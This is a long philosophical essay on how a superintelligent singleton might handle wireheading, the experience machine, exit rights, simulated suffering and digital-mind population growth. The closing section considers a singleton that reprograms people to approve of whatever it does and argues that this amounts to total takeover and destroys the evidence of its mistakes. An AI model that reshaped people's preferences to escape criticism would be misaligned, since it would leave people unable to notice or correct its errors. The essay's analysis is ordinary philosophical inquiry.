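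Most people refuse. The philosopher Dan Weijers gave Nozick's 1974 version to 79 first-year students in New Zealand, and 66 of them (84%) chose reality. Some may have refused for reasons that have little to do with reality, but mistakes about the scenario don't explain most of the refusals. About a third of the refusers rejected part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down, and Weijers counted another tenth as adding something to it, such as a frightening machine. Without both groups, roughly three quarters of the remaining students still chose reality.

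Felipe De Brigard, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, suspected that people were simply attached to the lives they already had, so he reversed the question. He asked 72 American students to imagine learning that they had always lived in a machine, and to choose whether to stay or leave. One group heard nothing about their real lives. Another learned that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the results.

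| What participants had to imagine | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|
| They live in reality and could enter the machine (Weijers) | 84% |
| They live in the machine and know nothing about reality (De Brigard) | 54% |
| They live in the machine and are really in prison (De Brigard) | 13% |
| They live in the machine and are really rich artists in Monaco (De Brigard) | 50% |
| A stranger has spent half his life in each (Weijers) | 45.5% |

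If people cared overwhelmingly about reality, nearly everyone should have chosen to go to Monaco, where they could also have had a pleasant life. De Brigard concluded that people prefer whatever life they are used to, which psychologists call status quo bias. He still held this view in *REALITY DOESN'T MATTER* (2025), where he also mentions risk aversion.

His groups had only 24 people each, so the true figure for Monaco could easily be 30% or 70%. People may also choose to stay for reasons other than attachment to routine. Leaving the machine means losing everyone they know, and a woman might stay for her husband's sake, even if he is simulated. Another critic, Basil Smith, ran his own experiments and found that this difference between the two stories could exaggerate the apparent bias.

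In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers tried to remove the bias altogether. In his scenario, a stranger called Boris finds out that somebody has been switching him between reality and a machine without his noticing. Boris has spent half his life in each, and nearly all his best experiences came from the machine. Participants had to say which would be better for Boris from now on, ignoring the effects on his family. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* reports that 54.5% chose the machine. In an earlier test with slightly different wording, over 60% chose the machine for a Boris who had lived in both, and about 48% chose it for a stranger who had not.

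Weijers argued in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that status quo bias best explains why people refuse the machine. He later concluded, more modestly, that once the bias is mostly gone, the thought experiment gives no strong evidence for or against the theory that only mental states matter. That seems right, but nearly half of his participants still thought Boris would be better off with a real life that he would enjoy much less. People apparently disagree about this even when status quo bias has little effect on their answers. A singleton that imposed either life on everybody would overrule many people who may well be right.

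The choice also depends on what people would give up. Nozick meant his readers to compare the machine with an ordinary life, but Marginal Revolution's *Nozick's experience machine* (2006) asks at what age or income one should accept it, and says that someone on her deathbed obviously should if it would give her what feels like eighty more years. Someone in constant pain might reasonably enter much earlier, but would lose that reason if a singleton cured the pain.

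### Supplying as much as possible

Hedonistic utilitarianism combines hedonism with the view that one should produce the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, whoever feels it. It gives the best argument for supplying wireheading, and the argument has few steps. If a pleasant feeling is good because of how it feels, its cause doesn't matter. If it is equally good in anyone, a singleton should produce it wherever it can do so most efficiently. And human beings are very inefficient at feeling pleasure. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, most of which goes on things like seeing, moving and remembering. If a specially built system could feel the same pleasure on a fifth of a watt, it would produce a hundred times as much from the same energy. (Nobody knows the real figure.)

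Matter arranged for maximum pleasure is called hedonium or utilitronium. David Pearce writes on HedWeb that converting everything into it seems to be the inescapable result of applying classical utilitarianism to the whole universe. He points out that this would include converting people, so someone who expected a sudden explosion of machine intelligence might regard classical utilitarians who work on AI as a severe danger.

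Pearce suggests a compromise in which people and other sentient beings could keep their own region of space, and the singleton could convert the lifeless matter around it. Utilitarians who want to satisfy preferences, or only to prevent suffering, would mostly have no objection. The compromise removes the worst feature of the plan, which is that it destroys people to replace them with something happier.

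The difficulty of telling wanting from liking remains, on a much larger scale. If the singleton gave one patient a device that produced craving instead of pleasure, she could eventually tell someone, but utilitronium couldn't, because its designers would have left out everything that didn't contribute to pleasure, including speech. If they were wrong about what pleasure is, they might fill a galaxy with matter that feels nothing, or that feels something like an endless itch. A hedonist has more reason than anyone to worry about this, and so has a strong reason to wait, which wouldn't harm the lifeless matter.

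### Leaving people to choose

The case for letting someone wirehead herself rests on her right to run her own life. Mill's harm principle forbids stopping her for her own good, and the philosopher Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986) develops it into a theory of personal sovereignty, in which a person rules her own life much as a state rules its territory. On this theory, her right to choose doesn't depend on her choosing well, so the singleton needn't decide which theory of welfare is correct before letting her go ahead.

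Feinberg allows interference when a choice isn't voluntary enough, or for long enough to find out whether it is. He requires a choice to be more voluntary when the possible harm is more serious and harder to undo. Mill's example is a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may grab him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if he knows about the danger, Mill thinks the passer-by should usually let him cross. Someone who thinks a brain implant will make her a better pianist is like the man who doesn't know about the danger, while someone who still wants the implant after reading Portenoy's case report is like the man who does.

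The principle doesn't cover every wirehead, because some have children. Mill thought that a man whose drinking left him unable to support his family deserved punishment for failing his family, rather than for drinking. A singleton could feed and house a wirehead's children, which would remove the usual economic complaint, but a six-year-old would still lose his mother. It could reasonably ask parents to wait until their children had grown up. (Communities may also want rules of their own, which raises the different problem of what a group may decide for its members.)

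Permanent entry is a harder case. Mill argued that people should not be allowed to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give up all future freedom. Feinberg was less sure that such a contract would be wrong in itself, but thought a state could refuse to enforce it because checking whether people had agreed to it voluntarily would be too difficult and expensive. A singleton might be able to check this easily, which would greatly weaken Feinberg's practical reason for refusing irrevocable consent but not Mill's objection.

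### Reasons to restrict it

Yudkowsky's Fred the Deranged, with his electric shocks, now looks rather like one of Olds's rats. A singleton that leaves him alone needs a reason that concerns Fred himself, but the evidence about wanting gives it a reason to intervene, because Fred may not enjoy the shocks at all and may be unable to stop. If so, taking away the electrodes could give him back some control over his life, and a follower of Feinberg could agree to it.

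A more ambitious argument would apply even if Fred were blissful and in full control. In a 2007 essay, "Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)", Yudkowsky considers a pill that gives the joy of scientific discovery without the discovery. He says he wouldn't take it, because he values the discovery as well as the joy and doesn't think he values it only for the joy it brings. If happiness is one value among several, a world of wireheads has lost nearly everything else that made the future worth protecting, even though none of its inhabitants would complain.

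This is a good argument against making wireheading the singleton's goal. It is a much weaker reason to stop Fred, because a person can miss out on something valuable, such as writing a novel, without anyone having the right to force it on him.

Adaptive preferences, which people form because their options are poor, give a better reason for some restrictions. The philosopher Jon Elster named his book on the subject, *Sour Grapes* (1983), after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A lonely man with a tedious job may sincerely want to spend his life in a machine, but only because he has given up on having friends. De Brigard's prisoners show how strongly a bad alternative can affect the choice. If the singleton controls the economy, it is partly responsible for how bad the alternative is, so it shouldn't offer the machine as an easy substitute for improving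 the man's life.

But this reason doesn't justify a ban, because taking away the machine would leave the lonely man with the same tedious job and one fewer option. The singleton owes him a decent alternative and should then let him choose.

### Happiness that still varies

Pearce favours what he calls gradients of bliss, in which people would still have better and worse experiences but the whole range would be much higher. He doesn't propose that people spend their lives pressing a lever.

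Suppose ordinary life runs from −10 to +10 on a scale of feeling, and a change to the brain adds 20 to everything. The worst moments are then at +10 and the best at +30. Touching a hot stove still feels much worse than eating a good meal, so people still have a reason to move their hands away and to cook. If motivation depends on differences in feeling rather than the absolute level, they could hold jobs, raise children and argue about politics while feeling better than anyone does now. Some people are naturally cheerful and still get a lot done, which is modest evidence for this, though nobody has tested a shift as large as Pearce has in mind. The patients who had two days of elation are a warning that a raised mood can also feel like too much.

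A strict hedonist would see no reason to stop there. If the range runs from +10 to +30 and people spend their time evenly across it, they average +20, and keeping them permanently at +30 would be 50% better. They would then have no reason to do anything, but the singleton could look after them. So the proposal makes most sense to people who care about activity and relationships as well as pleasure, and most objections to wireheading don't apply to it.

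Pearce's proposal has its own problem with grief. A woman whose husband dies would drop to +10 and so feel as good at his funeral as she now feels at her happiest. Pearce could say that she would still fall a long way and still wish he were alive. Some people would find this a relief, while others would feel that she wasn't really mourning him. An adjustable range would let her choose to turn it down for a while. It would have to be hard to turn up quickly, or it would work like the electrode.

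### Bans, delays and trials

If the singleton allows wireheading, it has to decide how people may start and stop. It could instead ban wireheading completely, but electrodes and drugs are small and easy to hide, so enforcing a ban would mean searching many homes and checking many people for implants. A ban would also hurt people who need the technology for something else, such as Portenoy's patient, who had her electrode to treat pain.

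A waiting period interferes much less. It filters out impulsive choices and gives the singleton time to treat depression or correct a mistake about what the device does. Six months makes little difference to a healthy thirty-year-old who can still use the device afterwards. For someone who is dying or in agony, it could be most of the life she has left, so the wait should be shorter when the person would give up less by using the device.

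A reversible trial gives people information that no description can provide, but it may also change how they judge it. Only 16% of Weijers's students would leave reality for the experience machine, while 46% of De Brigard's first group would stay if they were already inside. The samples and questions differed, so the gap only suggests that many people who would never have entered for life would stay after a trial. If the pleasure came from an electrode, craving would add to the effect of habit. The trial should therefore end automatically, and people should decide whether to return only after spending some time outside.

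The delay should probably last weeks, with no reminders of the device nearby, though the exact length is an open question. When Olds switched off the current, his rat pressed the lever about seven more times and fell asleep, which suggests that the craving fades within minutes. But a single shock it had not pressed for was enough to start it pressing again, and Portenoy's patient kept demanding her device back after short breaks.

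Scheduled waking extends the same idea to long stays. Nozick's first version of the machine had people come out every two years to choose their next experiences. The person would need her memories back, including the memory of having entered, and enough time to think clearly. A week every two years would take up about 1% of her life. She would probably not enjoy it, and in Weijers's test, 9% of those who refused that version gave as their reason that coming out would be depressing. It is still a small sacrifice for the chance to correct a mistake that could otherwise last for decades. The wording of the question also matters, because inertia makes her more likely to stay inside if she has to ask to leave, and more likely to stay out if she has to ask to go back. Asking both ways on different days would show whether she has a firm preference or is just accepting the default.

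### One year inside

Suppose Elena, a forty-year-old translator with no children who might live another fifty years, asks for a device that produces continuous bliss. She has read about the risks, waited six months and completed a short trial. She consents to one year and signs an advance directive, which gives instructions for a time when she may no longer be able to judge well. In it, she tells the singleton to remove her from the device at the end of the year, whatever she says then. When the year ends, she refuses to leave.

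The earlier Elena has a good claim to be obeyed. She foresaw this refusal and said what to do about it, like Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The refusal may be only an effect of the device. Respecting directives like hers expands people's freedom as well as limiting it, because nobody could safely try wireheading for a limited time if the singleton ignored them.

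The later Elena can reply that people are allowed to change their minds. Someone who vowed at twenty never to marry isn't bound by the vow at forty. She also knows more than the earlier Elena, who was largely guessing, because she has spent a year in bliss. And she is the one who will suffer if the singleton disconnects her.

Philosophers have disagreed in much the same way about dementia. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. He asked what doctors should do if she had refused life-saving treatment in advance, while she was still well. He thought they should respect the refusal, because it expressed her view of what would make her whole life good, and she could no longer form such a view. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that this would let a contented patient die because of the values of someone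 she no longer resembled.

Elena's case is easier than Margo's because nobody has to die and the singleton can restore the ability to judge that the device may have damaged. It should follow the directive far enough to disconnect her, treat any withdrawal symptoms, and wait. The three weeks this takes are about a tenth of one per cent of the life she has left. If the craving fades and she is glad to be out, the device caused her refusal and the singleton was right to follow her earlier wish. If she remembers the year clearly, understands what she would be giving up and still wants to go back, the singleton should respect the later wish, because she has considered it carefully and has tried both lives. She may then return, with a new directive if she wants one.

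A hedonist would object that the three weeks only make her less happy. That is true if hedonism is correct and the device really produces pleasure, but Elena's own clear-headed testimony is among the best evidence about whether it does. The singleton might also keep disconnecting her until she gives the answer it prefers, so it should fix the number and length of the interruptions before she enters and accept whatever she decides at the end.

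The craving may not always fade. If Elena still begs for the device after several months but also says she wishes she didn't want it, she is in much the same state as Portenoy's patient. The singleton should then follow her directive, because it matches her present wish to be free of the craving. If she begs without any such regret, the case for following the directive is weaker, and keeping her from the device for the next fifty years would start to look like imprisonment.

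Without a directive, the singleton would have much less authority to pull Elena out. It could still interrupt her once to make sure she knows what she is doing, as Mill's passer-by could grab the man at the bridge. This would be especially important in an experience machine, because if Elena doesn't remember entering, she believes she is living an ordinary life and has never refused to leave. The singleton would have to tell her the truth, which she might wish she hadn't learned, before her answer about leaving meant much.

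## Preserving different ways of living

Elena could choose a year of bliss on her own, but many ways of living require other people. A woman can keep the Sabbath alone, but to live in a town that keeps it she needs neighbours who agree, and a language stays alive only if people speak it with each other. Groups that live in these ways make rules for their members, including children who did not choose to join. A singleton that wanted to preserve such groups would have to decide what each may do to its members, and whether to step in when one starts to disappear.

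### Why variety might matter

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that people make mistakes about what is good, so they should let one another try different "experiments of living" and see how they turn out. A singleton particularly needs such experiments because it has no neighbouring civilisation to learn from. But this is a much stronger reason to try a way of life than to keep it going forever. If the members of a commune were still miserable after a century, there would be little more to learn from continuing it. Mill also thought that a life that suits one person may stunt another, which is a more lasting reason for variety.

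Bostrom's idea of keeping an "internal ecology of different societies" would protect people from local mistakes much better than from the singleton's own. If a singleton contains ten societies, each with an independent 20% chance of going badly wrong, the chance that all ten fail is about one in ten million. But if there is also a 5% chance that the singleton makes a mistake that ruins all of them, the risk of total failure is slightly over 5%, and adding more societies can't bring it below 5%.

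Insurance does not require endless variety either. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, an essay about who should shape the long-term future, says that differences in values allow trades that benefit both sides and plausibly improve reflection, but also make conflict more likely. It puts the best number of powerholders at roughly 10,000 to 1 million, if they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do. Even a million is only about one in 8,200 of the people now alive. The estimate concerns who holds power rather than how everybody lives, but it suggests that the practical benefits of disagreement are a poor reason to preserve every way of living.

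Respect for choice supports variety more indirectly. People who are free to live as they like will usually live in different ways. But if they all freely came to live the same way, a singleton that cared only about their choices would have no reason to regret the loss of variety. Anyone who would still regret it must think variety is good in itself.

### A million identical lives

Suppose a singleton can create either a million people who all live the same happy life, down to the last thought, or a million people whose lives are equally happy but different. Either way, each person lives in a separate colony and never hears of the others. Many people would prefer the different lives. If they are right, variety has some value even when it benefits no one.

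They may instead doubt that a perfect copy adds anything. Bostrom argued in "Quantity of Experience" (2006) that two brains in exactly the same state have two streams of experience, but someone who disagrees will think the first option contains only one life. To avoid this dispute, we can give each of the million people a slightly different view from the window. The more varied lives still seem better, though perhaps by less.

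One way to make the idea precise is to suppose that each repetition of a life adds a fixed fraction *r* of what the previous one added. If the first life is worth *v*, then *n* identical lives are worth *v*(1 − *rⁿ*)/(1 − *r*). With *r* at 0.99, a million identical lives are worth only as much as 100 different ones. This would count heavily against filling a galaxy with utilitronium, which would repeat the same pleasure. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), distinguish theories on which value keeps growing with the resources people use well from theories on which it approaches a limit. The formula limits the total value of each kind of life, but a singleton could still add value by finding new kinds.

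The formula gives terrible results for suffering. It implies that a million identical lives of torture are only 100 times as bad as one. Applying the discount to happiness alone creates another problem. If each of the million lives contained 10 units of happiness and 1 of pain, the happiness would add up to 1,000 units and the pain to a million, so a world full of very happy people would count as a catastrophe.

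We also can't use the formula to decide whom to help. If one of the million is drowning, the existence of 999,999 people like her doesn't weaken her claim to be rescued. And if the universe is large enough to contain distant copies of everyone, the formula would make the value of having a child depend on events in galaxies that nobody will ever visit. Variety may therefore be a reason to create different people rather than similar ones, but it can't justify neglecting anyone who exists or keeping them in a way of living they want to leave.

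### Three designs

Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) follows its defence of the minimal state with a "framework for utopia" in which people form whatever communities they like. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) imagines a wizard who gives a ship to any group large enough to settle on a new chain of islands, and who later helps the settlers set up a united government called UniGov. Yampolskiy's *Personal Universes* (2019) proposes that superintelligent machines give everyone a simulated world of their own.

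| | Nozick's framework | Archipelago | Personal universes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Communities choose whom to admit | Communities admit people who accept their charters, and the capital admits anyone | Everyone has a universe, and people can visit or share one by agreement |
| Exit | Anyone may leave | UniGov provides free transport | People who share a universe can "divorce" |
| Resources | People keep what they justly own, and a community may redistribute among its members | Communities fund a common army, and people who leave a high-tax community may owe extra tax | A superintelligence allocates them |
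| Enforcement | The minimal state stops attacks and protects the right to leave | The army stops invasions and harmful pollution, and UniGov bans unwanted broadcasts | A superintelligence protects the physical world that runs the simulations |

Nozick begins with a thought experiment in which anyone can create a world, and anyone in it can leave and create another. Thousand Nations' *Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (2009) notes that he assumes people lose nothing by creating or leaving a world. If you create a world where everyone serves you, your servants will leave and create one without you. A world lasts only if none of its inhabitants can imagine another lasting world that they would rather live in. This limits how much anyone can take from the others, because they will leave as soon as they would do better without that person.

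Nozick argues that no single community would suit everyone, and illustrates this with a long list of very different people, including Elizabeth Taylor (Essential Scholars, *The Essential Robert Nozick*, 2023). He concludes that the only stable arrangement is a "meta-utopia" in which people can build and join many worlds (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2016).

In practice, leaving a community can be hard. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy / Justice 79* mentions the effort of finding out about other communities, and the danger that a community will hide them from its members. If a farmer would lose his house and friends by leaving, his neighbours can make staying almost as bad as that loss before he has reason to go. A singleton could protect him by offering land and transport, but then it would be doing more than a minimal state does. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed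 to Give Us Utopia?*, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas also denies that Nozick's framework is equivalent to the minimal state.

Alexander reaches a similar design from a problem with the harm principle. If only violence and theft count as harm, people can't protect themselves from subtler influences, such as cigarette advertisements or a colleague's open box of doughnuts at work. But counting indirect harms too would let nearly everyone describe what they dislike as a harm and demand a ban. In the Archipelago, dieters can found a town that bans open boxes of doughnuts without imposing the ban on anyone else.

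Some of Alexander's rules are too harsh for a singleton. If a community coerces someone who wants to leave, UniGov burns its city. A singleton could fly that person to safety, so it would have no need to destroy the homes of the neighbours, some of whom may also want to leave. The extra tax on people who leave is meant to stop parents from using one community's expensive schools and then moving somewhere cheaper. Alexander suggests paying it to UniGov, so that a lesbian doesn't have to subsidise the Christian town that oppressed her, but the tax would still make it harder for her to leave. A rich singleton could drop the tax and reimburse the schools itself.

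Each community in the Archipelago also decides how much outside information to let in. This protects a village that wants to live without television, but it weakens the insurance variety provides, because people in a bad society may never hear about better places they could copy or move to.

Yampolskiy's proposal avoids most of these disputes by separating people completely. He doubts that anyone can merge all of humanity's preferences without sacrificing some people's interests, so he suggests satisfying each person's preferences separately. He thinks this is better for everyone except those who want other people to get less of what they want.

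That exception is too narrow. A grandmother who hopes her grandchildren will speak Welsh wishes them no harm, but her hope is about her actual grandchildren, and simulated ones who speak perfect Welsh wouldn't fulfil it. If each Welsh speaker moved into their own universe, they could no longer speak Welsh to one another. Yampolskiy lets people share a universe if they agree on common values, but then they have to compromise, as they do now.

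He also thinks it is probably desirable for users to forget they are in a simulation. This would make a right of exit nearly useless, because people who believe they are in the real world won't ask to return to it.

### Children and the right to leave

Strict communities often defend their rules by saying that members are free to leave, but a child born into one has never agreed to its rules and may not know that anywhere else exists. Nozick thought that children must somehow learn about the alternatives, though he acknowledged that their parents might think it vital for them not to hear about a sexually permissive town a hundred miles away. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* adds that children who do learn about the alternatives could still be unable to cope outside if their education has been neglected.

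The United States Supreme Court considered a milder case in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16, but three Amish fathers took theirs out at 14 or 15, after eighth grade. They believed that high school would draw the children away from the life their religion demanded. The Court sided with the parents, partly because the Amish trained their teenagers for work and had supported themselves for centuries. Justice William Douglas dissented in part. Only one of the children had testified about her religious views. He wanted to hear from the others, because a child who misses high school may never become a pianist or an astronaut.

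The philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in 2002 that exit rights often fail the people who most need them. In many strict communities, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young and learn to see obedience as a virtue. By the time a woman has good reason to leave, she may have no money, no qualifications and several children. Okin also thought a woman shouldn't have to choose between mistreatment and losing everyone she loves, because she may want to stay and be treated fairly. Alexander concedes that making people leave their homes to escape oppression is unfair, but thinks being able to leave is still much better than being trapped.

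In *Culture and Equality* (2001), Brian Barry asked which losses a group may impose on people who leave it. Someone who leaves a church unavoidably loses its sacraments, and her old friends have a right to avoid her, but they may not get her fired. Property is a harder case. Hutterites, a Christian group who farm in colonies, own nearly everything in common, and in 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to give expelled members a share of their colony's assets. People could therefore work in a colony for decades and leave with almost nothing. Barry's approach suggests that the state should reduce losses like these.

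Kukathas defends much greater tolerance in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He thinks a group must let people leave but needn't prepare them for life elsewhere, even if it brings up its children badly. He worries that a state with the power to correct every community will impose its own idea of a good upbringing. Australia and Canada, for example, took many thousands of Indigenous children from their families to assimilate them, and often treated them horribly.

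This warning is serious for a singleton, since families would have no other state to flee to. But Kukathas's own theory depends on people being able to leave their communities, and a twelve-year-old who can't read and has never heard of another town can't realistically leave. The singleton could guarantee her some basic schooling, regular private conversations with someone from outside, and money in her own name that the community can't take. At six she would be too young to use any of this, so she would also need protection from violence at home. The singleton could do all of this without telling her that her parents' religion is false.

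Alexander's UniGov goes further and makes every child take a class about the other communities, which also gives a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world". The list of communities would be fairly easy to write, but the view of the world would be harder, because some communities would object to what it included. Villagers who believe God made the Earth in six days, for example, would see a lesson on evolution as an attack on their religion.

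Even a modest guarantee, such as the right to leave a community, could slowly end one way of living while barely affecting another. Suppose that 15% of each generation leaves. A community whose couples have two children each would shrink to about half its size in four generations, while one whose couples have six would grow to more than 40 times its size. It would be wrong to save the shrinking community by keeping its children ignorant, because that would take away their choices for the sake of other people's traditions.

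### Cruelty in private worlds

Yampolskiy says that people could be anything they want in their own universes, including malevolent. He suggests that the other inhabitants could be philosophical zombies, which act like people but feel nothing. Someone who tortured them would then hurt nobody, except perhaps himself, and the harm principle gives no grounds for stopping him. But if the inhabitants can feel pain, he is harming others, and doing it in his own universe doesn't make it a private matter.

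*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) considers games full of sentient characters who exist only for players to hurt. Players of ordinary computer games already kill thousands of opponents. If one in a thousand people alive today wanted victims who could feel, and each killed a thousand, there would be about 8.2 billion victims, equal to the current human population. Active sadism may be rare, but Sotala and Gloor point out that the Romans enjoyed watching gladiators and that many people still want criminals to suffer severely.

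Researchers with good intentions could cause far more pain than a sadist. They might simulate people to study their psychology and delete them afterwards, or rerun the history of life on Earth, including all its wild animal suffering.

A right of exit wouldn't protect the sentient characters people create in simulations, because their designers could make them want to stay or unable to imagine leaving. The singleton would need a rule about which minds people may create, and would have to treat every sentient character as an inhabitant with claims of its own. People could still choose hardship for themselves, such as frostbite on a simulated mountain, but they could not create a sentient companion who freezes to death to make the climb more dramatic.

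Enforcing this rule could require an alarming amount of inspection. A computer as efficient as a human brain could run a suffering mind while using no more power than a light bulb. If anybody could build one at home, the singleton would have to search every home.

The singleton could do much better if it ran the computers, as it would in Yampolskiy's design, because it could check a program before starting it without watching what the user did afterwards. It could keep a list of character designs that it is confident feel nothing. People could use those designs in any story, however ugly, and nobody would record it. Anyone who wanted to create a mind outside the list would have to accept visits from an inspector, much as foster parents do now.

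The accuracy of the list would depend on the singleton's theory of consciousness. Sotala and Gloor note that the simpler the programs that can suffer, the more likely someone who doesn't care about suffering is to create large numbers of them. The inspection could be light if only elaborate minds can suffer, but the singleton might have to examine ordinary office software if very simple programs can. It should be cautious in doubtful cases, because banning a character that feels nothing makes a game less realistic, while allowing one that feels pain could create billions of victims.

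### How groups disappear without an enemy

Even if the singleton protects everyone's right to leave, prevents cruelty and otherwise leaves groups alone, many groups could still disappear. In the 1960s the biologist Sol Spiegelman put the genetic material of a virus, a strand of RNA, into a test tube with everything it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved a sample to a fresh tube. The strands that copied fastest took over. After 74 generations the strand had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220 (Sotala 2012, *Technology will destroy human nature*). It had lost the parts that a virus needs outside a test tube, because they only slowed its copying.

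In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom feared something similar for people. Humour, music and play may have survived partly because they helped our ancestors find mates and allies. If future minds could compete better without them, minds that did nothing but work and copy themselves might gradually replace the rest. Consciousness could disappear in the same way. He argued that, under some conditions, the only remedy would be a coordinated policy that changed which kinds of minds reproduce most successfully. No group could do this alone, because it would lose ground to groups that didn't take part.

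A small difference in growth rates can turn one of two equal groups into a small minority. If one group grows by 1% a year and the other by 3%, after 200 years the second is about 50 times as large as the first ((1.03/1.01)²⁰⁰ ≈ 50). The slower group has grown to seven times its original size and nobody has harmed it, but its share of the population has fallen from half to under 2%. If the two groups vote together on schools or holidays, the slower group will lose whenever they disagree.

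Whether the singleton should interfere depends partly on why the faster group is growing. If people join because they hear about its way of living and prefer it, the singleton has little reason to interfere, provided they were free to refuse. If the group grows because its members have more children, the slower group may shrink as a share of the population even though nobody has rejected its way of living.

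Digital minds could multiply much faster than humans. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) note in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that anyone with enough hardware can copy software almost instantly, so population changes that take humans centuries could happen within a small part of a lifetime. If one mind and all its copies each made another copy every day, they would outnumber living humans after 33 days and could outvote them. If every mind had an equal right to a basic income, the payment would soon fall below what a human needs to survive, though a digital mind might still live on it comfortably.

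### Limiting growth or sharing resources

A singleton that wanted to stop the slower group from being crowded out could limit reproduction, give each group a fixed share of resources, or subsidise the slower one. The table applies these policies to the two groups after 200 years. It assumes that total resources stay the same and that scarcity doesn't slow either group's growth.

| Policy | Slower group's share of resources | Resources of each member of the slower group, compared with the start | Resources of each member of the faster group, compared with the start |
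|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every person | 2% | 1/188 | 1/188 |
| Half of the resources for each group | 50% | 1/7 | 1/369 |
| Both groups limited to 1% growth | 50% | 1/7 | 1/7 |
| A subsidy that guarantees the slower group 10% | 10% | 1/37 | 1/205 |

Limiting growth leaves nobody worse off than under the other policies, but it interferes most directly with people's lives. Under China's one-child policy, for example, officials forced many women to have abortions or be sterilised. A singleton could instead offer contraception to everyone and a pension to people without children, but those measures might not work on a group that regards large families as a religious duty.

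Fixed shares let people have as many children as they like, but their own group must support those children from its share. That seems fair to the parents but not to the children, who didn't choose to be born into a large family and would have about a fiftieth of what children in the slower group have. They would have good reason to move to the slower group, which might close its borders to protect its share. The right to leave would then be worth much less to the people who needed it. A group could also split in two to claim a second share, so the singleton would have to give shares to the original members, who could pass them on, rather than to whatever groups existed later.

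Subsidies are gentler. The singleton could pay for teachers of a dying language, or buy land for herders whose neighbours are crowding them out. But paying people to remain in a group also penalises them for leaving, and a village might stay together long after everyone had lost interest in its customs. It would be better to pay for a school that anyone can attend. Subsidies also can't help a slower group keep up with a faster one for long. In the example, guaranteeing the slower group 10% takes little from its rivals, but it still leaves everybody much poorer than at the start.

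None of these policies can allow unlimited reproduction and also give everyone a decent income when resources are finite. A singleton could put off choosing between the two for centuries if it governed only human beings, because their numbers change slowly and it could find more resources. Many human populations also stop growing without compulsion. But the singleton would have to choose almost at once if it also governed minds that can copy themselves daily.

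Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who wants to create a new mind could be required to post a bond large enough to meet the mind's needs, or to obtain a permit under a quota. A mind that copies itself might have to share its one vote with the copies. A bond would protect new minds from poverty, but it would let the rich create more minds and so favour whichever ways of living make the most money. A quota avoids this if people can't sell their permits.

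"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" also considers giving 99.99% of all resources to digital minds that can get far more well-being from them than humans can, and 0.01% to humans. If the digital economy grew to a million times the size of today's economy, the human share would be 100 times everything people now have. Someone who wants to maximize well-being would lose almost nothing, and humans would have enough room for a great many villages and religions. The arrangement would work only if the fast-growing digital majority could not later vote to take the humans' share, or never wanted to.

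Privileges for humans can easily become prejudice. Shulman and Bostrom hold that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. To test a rule for digital minds, they propose asking whether we would accept it for humans in the same circumstances. If people could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste, most societies would probably limit how many they could make. A digital mind could fairly object to a limit that applied only to digital minds, but it would have a much weaker objection to one that applied to anyone who could reproduce that quickly.

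## Changing what people want

Nearly every policy a singleton might adopt would upset someone. If it replaced meat with substitutes, some diners would miss real lamb, and if it limited births, a group that regards large families as a duty would resent it. A singleton that could alter minds could prevent such objections by making people approve of whatever it did. That would end most conflict over its policies, but it would also destroy the best evidence that a policy was a mistake.

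### Approval on demand

A commenter under Yudkowsky's 2008 post about unlimited power said that if you impose a single utopia, everyone who wanted a different one will hate you. Another commenter replied that someone with unlimited power could make everybody constantly happy and reprogram their minds to approve of everything he did. Nobody would then complain or need free will any more, according to this commenter.

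One reader agreed that this would work, but pointed out that whoever did it would have taken over the world more completely than anyone in history, because people would have lost even the ability to notice. Another thought the original remark was about what people would say if they heard the plan beforehand, since nobody would complain after you blew up the Earth either. A third observed that the plan makes sense only for someone who wants people's approval but doesn't care about their existing values.

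The proposer compared the plan to preventing a suicide. He also argued that a person's future preferences outnumber her present ones and so deserve more weight. If you see a man about to saw into his own leg, you stop him because of what he will want a second from now, even though at this moment he only wants to cut the wood.

But the man with the saw already dislikes pain, so stopping him serves a preference he has. A woman who survives a suicide attempt keeps her own judgement and may still conclude that she wants to die, whereas reprogramming would replace her judgement. Counting future preferences doesn't help, because the singleton decides what they will be. Suppose it could either ban music or force everyone to play the violin, and could make everyone glad of whichever it chose. Fifty years of approval would follow either way, so the approval can't be a reason to choose one over the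 other.

By Bayes' rule, learning that people approve of a policy multiplies the odds that it is good by the chance that they would approve of a good policy divided by the chance that they would approve of a bad one. If people approve of 80% of good policies and 20% of bad ones, this ratio is 4, and approval is fairly good evidence. If the singleton guarantees approval, both chances are 100%, the ratio is 1, and approval doesn't change the odds.

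Approval can also work as permission. A patient's consent makes surgery acceptable when it would otherwise be an assault, but the surgeon has to get it before she operates. If the operation itself could make the patient consent, requiring consent would not protect anyone.

None of this discredits every preference that a policy has shaped. Most people who learned to read are glad they did, and the schooling is part of the reason. But schools don't fix what their former pupils will think of them, and plenty of adults hate the ones they went to. Their gratitude counts for something because it could have failed to appear. (The adaptive preferences of someone with poor options are in between, since his circumstances push him towards one answer without guaranteeing it.)

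### The God Machine

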